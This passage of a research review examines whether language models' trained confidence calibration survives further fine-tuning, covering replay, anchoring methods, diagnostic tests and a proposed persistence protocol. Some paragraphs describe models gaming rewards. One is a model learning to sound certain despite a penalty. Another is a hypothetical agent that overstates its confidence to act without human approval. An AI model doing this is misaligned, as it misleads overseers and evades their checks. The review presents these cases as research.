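Training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have studied more directly whether this behavior lasts. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which harmless fine-tuning made models less safe, but their own results are more mixed. They fine-tuned four aligned models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data.

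Harmful responses generally became more common in the first two passes and less common after that. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been at the start, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was less safe on average. Training past the early drop in safety may therefore matter as much as the choice of data.

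Some of the apparent damage was also measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Calibration tests are open to a similar error, because a model that has learned to answer with one letter may stop giving its confidence in the requested format. The result then depends on how researchers treat the missing numbers.

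Graded confidence is likely to be more fragile than refusals. If fine-tuning lowers a model's chance of refusing a harmful request from 99% to 90%, the model still refuses most of the time. But if fine-tuning raises its confidence from 70% to 85% on answers that are right 70% of the time, its confidence in all of those answers is 15 points too high. The right confidence also changes as a model learns, whereas learning chemistry shouldn't change how it responds to a request for help with a crime.

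Later training can remove abstention altogether, but it may only partly degrade numerical confidence. Training on TOFU eliminated abstention in the models that Shen and colleagues tested. When Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same dataset, its Brier score rose by 0.147, and much of that rise could have come from lower accuracy. The two studies used different models and tests, so this comparison is only suggestive. Distorted confidence scores are also easier to repair. If they still rank the answers well, a developer can rescale them, but rescaling can't restore an "I don't know" that the model never gives.

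Small changes to the weights are therefore likely to harm calibration before they harm refusals, and large changes could destroy either. None of these experiments measured both calibration and refusals in the same fine-tuned model.

### Replay and smaller updates

The usual defence against forgetting is experience replay, which mixes earlier examples into the new training. When Shihab and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but coverage fell by 22.8. All ten standard methods they tried left a coverage loss of 22 to 30 points. Replay can help a model keep giving the right answers, but it also changes the model's probabilities, so a threshold set before the training no longer fits them.

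Replay did more for abstention. These are the shares of unanswerable questions on which human judges found that the model admitted its ignorance, with the range covering the three sets of new facts:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 0–7% | 4–15% |
| Experience replay | 49–81% | 64–78% |
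| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, but it hardly helped. Restricting the update to LoRA's small set of weights hardly helped either.

SEAT, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, combines sparse updates with a penalty. It freezes a random selection of the model's weights and trains the rest. It also copies each training question with an invented name in place of the real subject, and penalises the new model for answering the copy differently from the original model:

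$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new facts}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{original}}(y \mid \tilde x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(y \mid \tilde x)\bigr).$$

Here *x̃* is the altered question, *γ* sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the model learns where one author was born, the penalty discourages it from inventing a birthplace for an unfamiliar author. Models trained with SEAT learned the new facts almost perfectly. The scores in the table measure only whether a model abstains, so it is unknown whether SEAT would also preserve a confidence of 70%.

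FINCH changes the size of the training steps instead. Prashant and colleagues prove that the increase in loss on old tasks from one step is at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L ,$$

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size, *L* is the current loss on the new data, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. FINCH makes *η* proportional to 1/√*L*, so the model takes steps half as large when the loss is 4 as when it is 1. This nearly eliminated the average loss on general benchmarks, but the rise in Brier score was only 38% smaller than with ordinary SFT. STM limited that rise to 1.9 points, but its model had learned almost none of the new facts.

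### Anchoring to an earlier model

SEAT's penalty is a form of anchoring, which uses an earlier version of the model as a reference. The best reference may be a checkpoint from early in fine-tuning rather than the model from before it. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. This happened both in image classifiers and in Llama 3 8B learning to answer science questions.

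Their method saves the model at the early point, chosen using separate validation questions, then restarts training with a KL penalty for departing from the saved model's predictions. A second penalty treats an example as less certain when the saved model's activations for it are far from those typical of its class. They report better calibration than earlier methods on eight models, three of them language models. The method protects calibration within one round of training, but these results don't show whether calibration survives the next round.

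Over several rounds, the protection depends on which model serves as the reference. RLHF usually penalises divergence from the model at the start of the current round, so the reference changes every round. If each round can shift average confidence by three points, five rounds can shift it by 15. Keeping the original calibrated model as the reference would limit the total shift to three points, but it would also hold confidence near its old level when accuracy changes. If a model's accuracy on chemistry rises from 40% to 60%, the penalty pulls its confidence back towards 40%.

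Even with a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model, training may still change the few words that express confidence. In Sahoo's experiment, the penalty was 0.1 times the KL divergence. If the original model used confident wording in 10% of its responses, using it every time would add a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.3, for a penalty of 0.23 points. The bonus for confident wording was up to 0.5 points, so the model could still gain by always sounding certain.

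*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how much a model's outputs change, not how accurate its stated confidence is. It also shows why keeping a calibration reward during later training may not be enough. Suppose an AI agent may act without human approval only if it states at least 80% confidence, and its training also rewards it for acting alone. An agent with a 60% chance of success loses, on average, (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 points under the Brier score by stating 80% instead of 60%. If acting alone is worth more than 0.04 points, training favours the exaggeration. One remedy the paper proposes is to have a separate critic, trained only for accuracy, report the confidence.

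## Which experiments would tell durable calibration from surface imitation?

A good calibration score after training has at least four possible explanations, which differ in where the model's number comes from:

- Copying: the model states numbers about as often as they appeared in its training data, whatever the question.
- Topic lookup: the model recognises the subject and states how often it is right on that subject.
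- Consistency reporting: the model states how firmly it favours one answer.
- Self-estimation: the model estimates the chance that this particular answer is right.

A real model may mix these. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence followed accuracy on familiar questions and consistency on distant ones. The mix matters because copying and topic lookup don't use the model's own uncertainty, and consistency reporting fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

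Copying the training numbers gives a low ECE only if they cluster around the model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and half its training targets are 90% and half are 30%. If it states those two numbers at random, it is right 60% of the time at both levels, so its ECE is 0.30. If it states about 60% every time, its ECE is near zero.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports this kind of clustering in small Qwen2.5 models. On 842 questions, 28% of which the models got right, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 after calibration, against 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, stated confidence never exceeded 50%. Agreement scored twice as high on the separation term of the Brier score (0.064 against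 0.032), so the less informative signal had the better ECE.

The tests below separate the four explanations because each leads to a different set of results:

| Test | Copying | Topic lookup | Consistency reporting | Self-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC within one topic | 0.5 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Confidence on questions the model reliably gets wrong | Same as elsewhere | The topic's average | High | Low |
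| Control copy trained on shuffled labels | Does as well | Does worse | Does worse | Does worse |
| Reworded question, same answer | Unrelated to meaning | No change | No change | No change |
| Reordered options that change the answer | Unrelated to the change | No change | Low in every order | Follows accuracy |
| Teaching the model a true fact | No change | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Teaching the model a falsehood | No change | No change | Rises | Stays low |
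| Shifting the model's internal uncertainty | No change | No change | Moves | Moves |
| Second way of reporting confidence | No agreement | Agreement between topics only | Agreement | Agreement |

Most of these tests can rule out copying or topic lookup. But a set of tests can't distinguish consistency reporting from self-estimation unless it includes questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, because the two differ clearly only on those questions.

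### How far topic lookup can go

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions. It gets 90 right in history and 30 in chemistry, and it states a confidence of 0.9 for every history answer and 0.3 for every chemistry answer. Its confidence equals its accuracy in both subjects, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

There are 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which makes 9,600 pairs. A right history answer has higher confidence than a wrong chemistry answer in 90 × 70 = 6,300 of them. The two answers tie whenever they come from the same topic, which happens in 90 × 10 + 30 × 70 = 3,000 pairs. The pooled AUROC is therefore

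$$\frac{6300 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3000}{9600} = 0.81 .$$

The Brier score is also good, at 0.15, compared with 0.24 for a model that always states 0.6. Yet the AUROC is exactly 0.5 within both history and chemistry. The model looks well calibrated and fairly discriminating, but its stated confidence can't help a chemist decide which of its chemistry answers to check.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated the extreme case, in which every question has its own known difficulty. The predictor ignored the answer and gave the question's chance of being answered correctly as its confidence. Over 100,000 questions with ten answers each, its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83.

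This shortcut exists in real question sets. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the encoder achieved an AUROC of 0.83. When the training and test questions came from different domains, the AUROC fell to 0.58.

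A probe on Llama's own activations fell too, from 0.89 to 0.70, but its lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13. The question alone therefore accounted for most of the probe's score on familiar domains. The lead is the better measure of self-knowledge, but Seo and colleagues assume that the encoder captures all the relevant information in the question, and a larger encoder might capture more.

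Another language model makes a stricter baseline, because it may be able to predict what is difficult for AI models in general. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict whether hints and follow-up questions would sway its own answers. It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to predict the same Llama model, was right 76.5%. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that, across nine behavioural tests, a model's description of itself predicted its behaviour no better than other models' descriptions of themselves did. Both results concern behaviour rather than correctness, but the same comparison would work for confidence.

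### Scoring within topics

The direct remedy is to compare right and wrong answers only within the same topic. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooled AUROC can reverse the ranking of two methods. A method that gives high scores on an easy test and low scores on a hard one can get a higher pooled AUROC than a method that better separates right from wrong answers within each test.

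*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question, using five reasoning models and four scores based on token probabilities. In all 20 combinations of model and score, the score was better at finding questions the model usually got right than at finding the right answers to a given question. For GPT-OSS-20B, every score was near chance at finding the right answers. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while information about the answer was concentrated near the end. This suggests that confidence stated before the reasoning will mostly reflect difficulty.

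Cacioli grouped test questions by how often the model got them right, which controls for difficulty rather than subject. Confidence training greatly improved the overall AUROC but produced no reliable improvement within any group. The trained model's confidence was nearly binary, so it had limited ability to rank questions of similar difficulty.

Scoring within topics needs many more questions. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured AUROC for 33 models in six areas of MMLU, but half of its 198 scores rest on 20 errors or fewer. With 20 errors and 80 right answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a difference of 0.10 between two topics could easily be due to chance. Pooling same-topic pairs across all topics before computing the AUROC makes better use of small topics.

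The choice of topics also matters. In the same study, subjects within an area were no more alike in their AUROCs than subjects from different areas, so broad labels such as "science" may hide finer topics that a model can still look up. To help with this, researchers can group questions by difficulty, predicted from the question text alone, as well as by subject.

### Questions the model reliably gets wrong

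Yax and colleagues used questions with high consistency and low accuracy to separate consistency reporting from accuracy. A sharper version, which is a proposal, would match these questions with ones that the model reliably gets right:

1. Ask each question 20 times, with the options in varying order, and keep those on which at least 18 answers agree.
2. Divide these into questions where the common answer is right and questions where it is wrong.
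3. Pair each wrong question with a right one that has the same topic and the same level of agreement.
4. Measure how often the right question in a pair gets higher confidence, counting ties as half.

Consistency reporting would score about 0.5 because both members of each pair are equally consistent, and topic lookup would also score 0.5. A score well above 0.5 would show that confidence contains information about correctness beyond topic and consistency. It would not show where that information comes from, so the question-only encoder should be tested on the same pairs.

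The questions have to be matched strictly on how many answers agree. Even among questions with at least 18 agreeing answers, the shared answer is more likely to be right when 20 agree than when 18 do, and a model could score above 0.5 from that difference alone.

### Training on shuffled labels

Cacioli trained a control version of the model on targets shuffled among the questions, and its confidence on new trivia questions was useless. Copying therefore can't explain the gain in the version trained on real targets.

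The control was harder to interpret on MMLU, a new test. The AUROC was 0.535 before training, 0.616 after training on real targets and 0.523 after training on shuffled ones. But the software could extract an answer from only 66 of the shuffled copy's 498 responses, compared with 470 for the copy trained on real targets, so the two scores cover largely different questions.

Shuffling labels across the whole training set can't rule out topic lookup, because it destroys the topic averages too. A proposed further control would shuffle labels only within each topic, which would preserve those averages. In the history and chemistry example, a copy of the model trained this way could still learn to state 0.9 and 0.3 and reach an AUROC of 0.81. If the copy trained on real labels did no better, its training would have taught it only the topic averages.

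### Rewording, reordering and changing the answer

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish changes to a prompt that should leave the output unchanged from changes that should alter it in a particular way. Tests of confidence need both kinds of change. If a model always states 60% confidence, rewording a question won't change that number, but neither will changes that should raise or lower it.

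Xia and colleagues built three measures on this idea. The first tests whether confidence stays the same when the prompt changes but the answer does not. The second tests whether differently worded answers with the same meaning get the same confidence. The third, sensitivity, tests whether confidence differs more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. They applied these measures to 10 ways of estimating confidence in 11 models. Most estimates were stable but distinguished poorly between answers with different meanings.

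Low sensitivity undermines any claim of self-estimation. If a model assigns 80% confidence to both Paris and Lyon as the answer to the same question, at least one figure is badly wrong. The simulated predictor that used only difficulty had zero sensitivity, despite its excellent ECE.

Reordering the options is a harsher test than rewording the question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured how consistent four models' answers were on six sets of questions, some with correct answers and some about beliefs. Average consistency was 0.913 after a paraphrase and 0.407 after a change in option order. The study measured answers rather than confidence, but its results suggest that a confidence test is more likely to find problems by reordering options than by paraphrasing questions.

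A useful test would record both the answer and the confidence for each order. Confidence should stay the same if the answer does, but if the answer keeps changing, confidence should be low in every order, even one where the model happens to be right. Xi and colleagues used four orders in this way.

### Teaching or removing a fact

Changing what a model knows is the best test of whether its confidence depends on its knowledge, because the experimenter controls the cause. Park and colleagues did this with invented events. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), Fu, Wu and colleagues taught facts to seven aligned models and asked each whether it could answer questions correctly. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of their judgements fell in six. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points and the AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519.

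The result shows that a model's judgement of what it knows can fail to keep up with what it learns. It isn't evidence against confidence training, which these models had not been through. When Fu and colleagues then trained the models' judgement as well, all seven ended with a higher AUROC than they started with.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) provides a good template for teaching models new facts. They invented 25 facts in each of six categories, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and wrote ten training sentences for each fact. They found that models learn to recognise a fact as true before they can produce it. Experimenters should therefore compare a model's confidence with the answers it gives, not with whether it has seen the fact.

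To separate new knowledge from familiarity with a subject, researchers could take two copies of a calibrated model and teach each a different set of invented facts on the same topics. This design is a proposal. If *c*₁(A) is the first copy's average confidence on its own set A, and *c*₂(B) is the second copy's on its own set B, the effect of learning on confidence is

$$D_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[c_1(A) - c_1(B) + c_2(B) - c_2(A)\bigr].$$

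The same formula with accuracy in place of confidence gives *D*ₐ. Suppose both copies are right on 85% of the facts they learned, with an average confidence of 70%, and on 5% of the others, with an average confidence of 30%. Then *D*ₐ is 0.80 and *D*c is 0.40, so confidence moved half as far as accuracy. Topic lookup would give a *D*c of zero, since both copies have seen the same topics.

Another proposed test is to teach the model falsehoods, which would help separate consistency reporting from self-estimation. Each falsehood has to conflict with something else the model has learned, such as a birth date later than the publication of the person's best-known book. If the falsehood is isolated, the model may contain nothing that indicates the new claim is wrong, and high confidence would be reasonable.

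Updating or removing facts needs more care. After Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. A model asked to rate the old answer could therefore remain confident in it. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), a study of very small models, reports that erased knowledge partly returned when the researchers erased other concepts. In one model, the loss on an erased concept fell from 8.91 to 4.85 after two further erasures, compared with 0.05 before any editing. Researchers should check that a fact is still missing each time they measure confidence.

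Editing can also disturb confidence for reasons unrelated to the fact. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which editing left models underconfident on the edited facts. A removal test for confidence therefore needs an unedited copy of the model and a control matched for general damage. The paper includes both in its own experiments, which study how models use outside evidence.

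### Changing the model's internal state

An experimenter can also shift the model's activations and see whether its confidence changes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in Gemma 3 27B, using the difference between the model's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

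This method alone can't rule out topic lookup. If a model is confident about history and doubtful about chemistry, the difference between its high-confidence and low-confidence activations will partly reflect the difference between the two subjects. A fairer test, again a proposal, would derive the direction from consistent and inconsistent answers within one topic, then apply it in another. Experimenters would also have to check how much applying the direction changes the answers themselves, because if the answers become less consistent, lower confidence may still be correct.

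Experiments that steer or train a model with chosen activation directions need random directions as a control. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) shifted the activations of Llama 3.3 70B along a direction associated with ambiguous questions and along 20 random ones. The ambiguity direction beat most of the random ones in only some settings. In the same study, training the model with a set of ambiguity directions improved calibration, but training with random sets also improved it, although by less. Without that comparison, the whole improvement would have looked like evidence for the ambiguity directions.

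### A second way of reporting confidence

If training has taught a model to report a real internal estimate, the estimate should show up in more than one kind of report. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, to give it as one of five verbal labels, and to decide whether to answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above two-thirds.

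The models' confidence numbers, confidence labels and decisions to answer or pass barely agreed. Rank correlations (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions. The models stated confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet passed on 26.8% of those questions. None of the models had received special calibration training, so these figures are a baseline for judging a trained model.

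Different measures of a model's confidence may agree more closely in stronger models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with the probability a model gave to its answer being true. The AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.920, respectively, for a DeepSeek model, and 0.937 and 0.959 for Claude Sonnet. The two measures still differed in scale, with ECEs of 0.029 and 0.133 for DeepSeek. The test had only 99 questions per model, so the smaller differences mean little.

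Rewording a confidence question may leave the process behind the model's answer largely unchanged. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-3B that inflate its stated confidence. Across three other wordings of the confidence question, six to eight of the ten most important parts stayed the same. A second measure of confidence should therefore use a different kind of task, such as a bet or a choice between two questions, rather than another request for a percentage.

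If a calibrated model also succeeded on a kind of report it wasn't trained to give, that would be strong evidence of a shared estimate. Failure is weaker evidence against one, because a model may have an estimate without having learned to use it in the new task. Steyvers and colleagues saw almost no transfer between ratings and comparisons, though models could learn both. To check whether a calibrated model that fails has such an estimate, researchers can give it a few examples of the new task and see whether it learns faster than an uncalibrated model.

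### How much calibration error is noise?

Even perfect calibration doesn't produce an ECE of zero on a finite test. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, which fall into ten equal bins of 100, and its accuracy is about 70%. The number of right answers in each bin varies by chance, so the bin's accuracy has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} = 0.046 .$$

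The ECE averages the size of these gaps without regard to sign, so they can't cancel out. For a bell-shaped distribution, the average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.046 = 0.037, or nearly 0.04. In general, with *N* questions in *M* equal bins and an accuracy of *a*, the noise floor is about

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,a(1-a)}{N}} .$$

The floor is 0.12 with 100 questions and 0.012 with 10,000. It is somewhat lower if the model's confidence varies widely, because luck has less effect on answers whose chance of being correct is near 0 or 1.

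Subtracting the floor from a measured ECE would correct too much. If every bin in the 1,000-question test had a true gap of 0.05, the expected ECE would be about 0.056, not the 0.087 you get by adding the floor to the gap. Researchers would do better to simulate the test many times, treating each stated confidence as the true chance of a right answer, and see how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the measured one.

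Using more bins raises the ECE that even a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to get on a finite test. On the same 842 answers, Ghosh and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with 15. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 with ten bins, but a difference of 0.001 from the probe is far too small to matter on a test of that size.

### A protocol for persistence

Existing experiments either supply confidence targets at every stage of training or track calibration that nobody deliberately trained. The protocol proposed below would test whether trained calibration survives ordinary updates.

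1. Start with one aligned model and make three copies. Train the first on questions, answers and real confidence targets, the second on the same data with shuffled targets, and the third on the questions and answers alone.
2. Measure all three on a fixed set of several thousand questions, both familiar and new. Record accuracy, ECE, Brier score, AUROC within topics and the share of replies without a usable number. Measure refusals on a fixed set of harmful requests.
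3. Train every copy on the same unrelated data, with no confidence statements in it. Save the models after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.
4. Repeat the measurements on each saved model.
5. Retrain the saved models on small sets of real confidence targets, and count how many examples each needs to reach the first copy's original score.

Several kinds of unrelated training are worth testing, since learning facts, following instructions and earning rewards for right answers may affect confidence differently. Each run needs repeating with different random seeds. Using the same questions throughout reduces noise, because a lucky guess on a hard question is less likely to be mistaken for a change in the model.

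The copy trained without confidence targets shows how calibration would have changed anyway. Let *E* be the ECE of the calibrated copy and *E*₀ that of this control, both after *d* examples of later training. The share of the original benefit that remains is

$$R(d) = \frac{E_0(d) - E(d)}{E_0(0) - E(0)} .$$

Suppose the calibrated copy starts at 0.05 and the control at 0.30, and after 10,000 examples they are at 0.20 and 0.32. The benefit has fallen from 0.25 to 0.12, so 48% remains. This calculation is useful only if the starting benefit is much larger than the noise floor. The same formula also works with the Brier score, or with AUROC if the signs are reversed.

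A falling *R* could mean that the model has become worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, or only that its confidence scale has shifted. Researchers can check by using separate labelled questions to rescale each saved model's confidence. If rescaling restores the ECE and the AUROC within topics has not fallen, the scale was the problem. The AUROC within topics can also be used to detect a model that states the same confidence for every question.

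An experiment can compare how well calibration and refusals, another trained behaviour, survive further training. If the model still refuses 95% as often as before but keeps only half of its calibration benefit, calibration is the more fragile of the two under that training. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found that refusing harmful requests and abstaining for lack of knowledge depend on different directions in a model's activations. Numerical confidence may differ from both, so preserved refusals would be weak evidence that calibration had also survived.

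Fu and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment. They trained a small set of added weights to judge whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer a question, then froze those weights while teaching the model two further batches of trivia. The AUROC on new questions fell from 0.798 to 0.776 and then 0.754. When they retrained the added weights after each batch, the AUROC stayed near 0.80. In similar runs with a single batch, the standard deviation between random seeds was 0.009, so the total fall of 0.044 is probably not due to chance.

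That experiment is a milder test than an ordinary update, because later training could not overwrite the frozen weights. The new data was also more trivia, and the results cover only discrimination. They show that a judgement can stop matching the model's knowledge even when the weights that produce it stay the same.

The retraining step in the protocol would show whether a model that has lost its calibration relearns it faster than one that never had it. If the calibrated copy needs 100 examples and the copy trained without confidence targets needs 2,000, later training has probably hidden the skill rather than erased it. But the calibrated copy could have an advantage just from knowing how to write a confidence statement, and Lin and colleagues needed only 50 examples in a prompt to get good confidence estimates from GPT-3. The copy trained on shuffled targets controls for this, since it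 has learned the format without any link between number and question. If it needs as few examples as the calibrated copy, then the calibrated copy has kept only the format.
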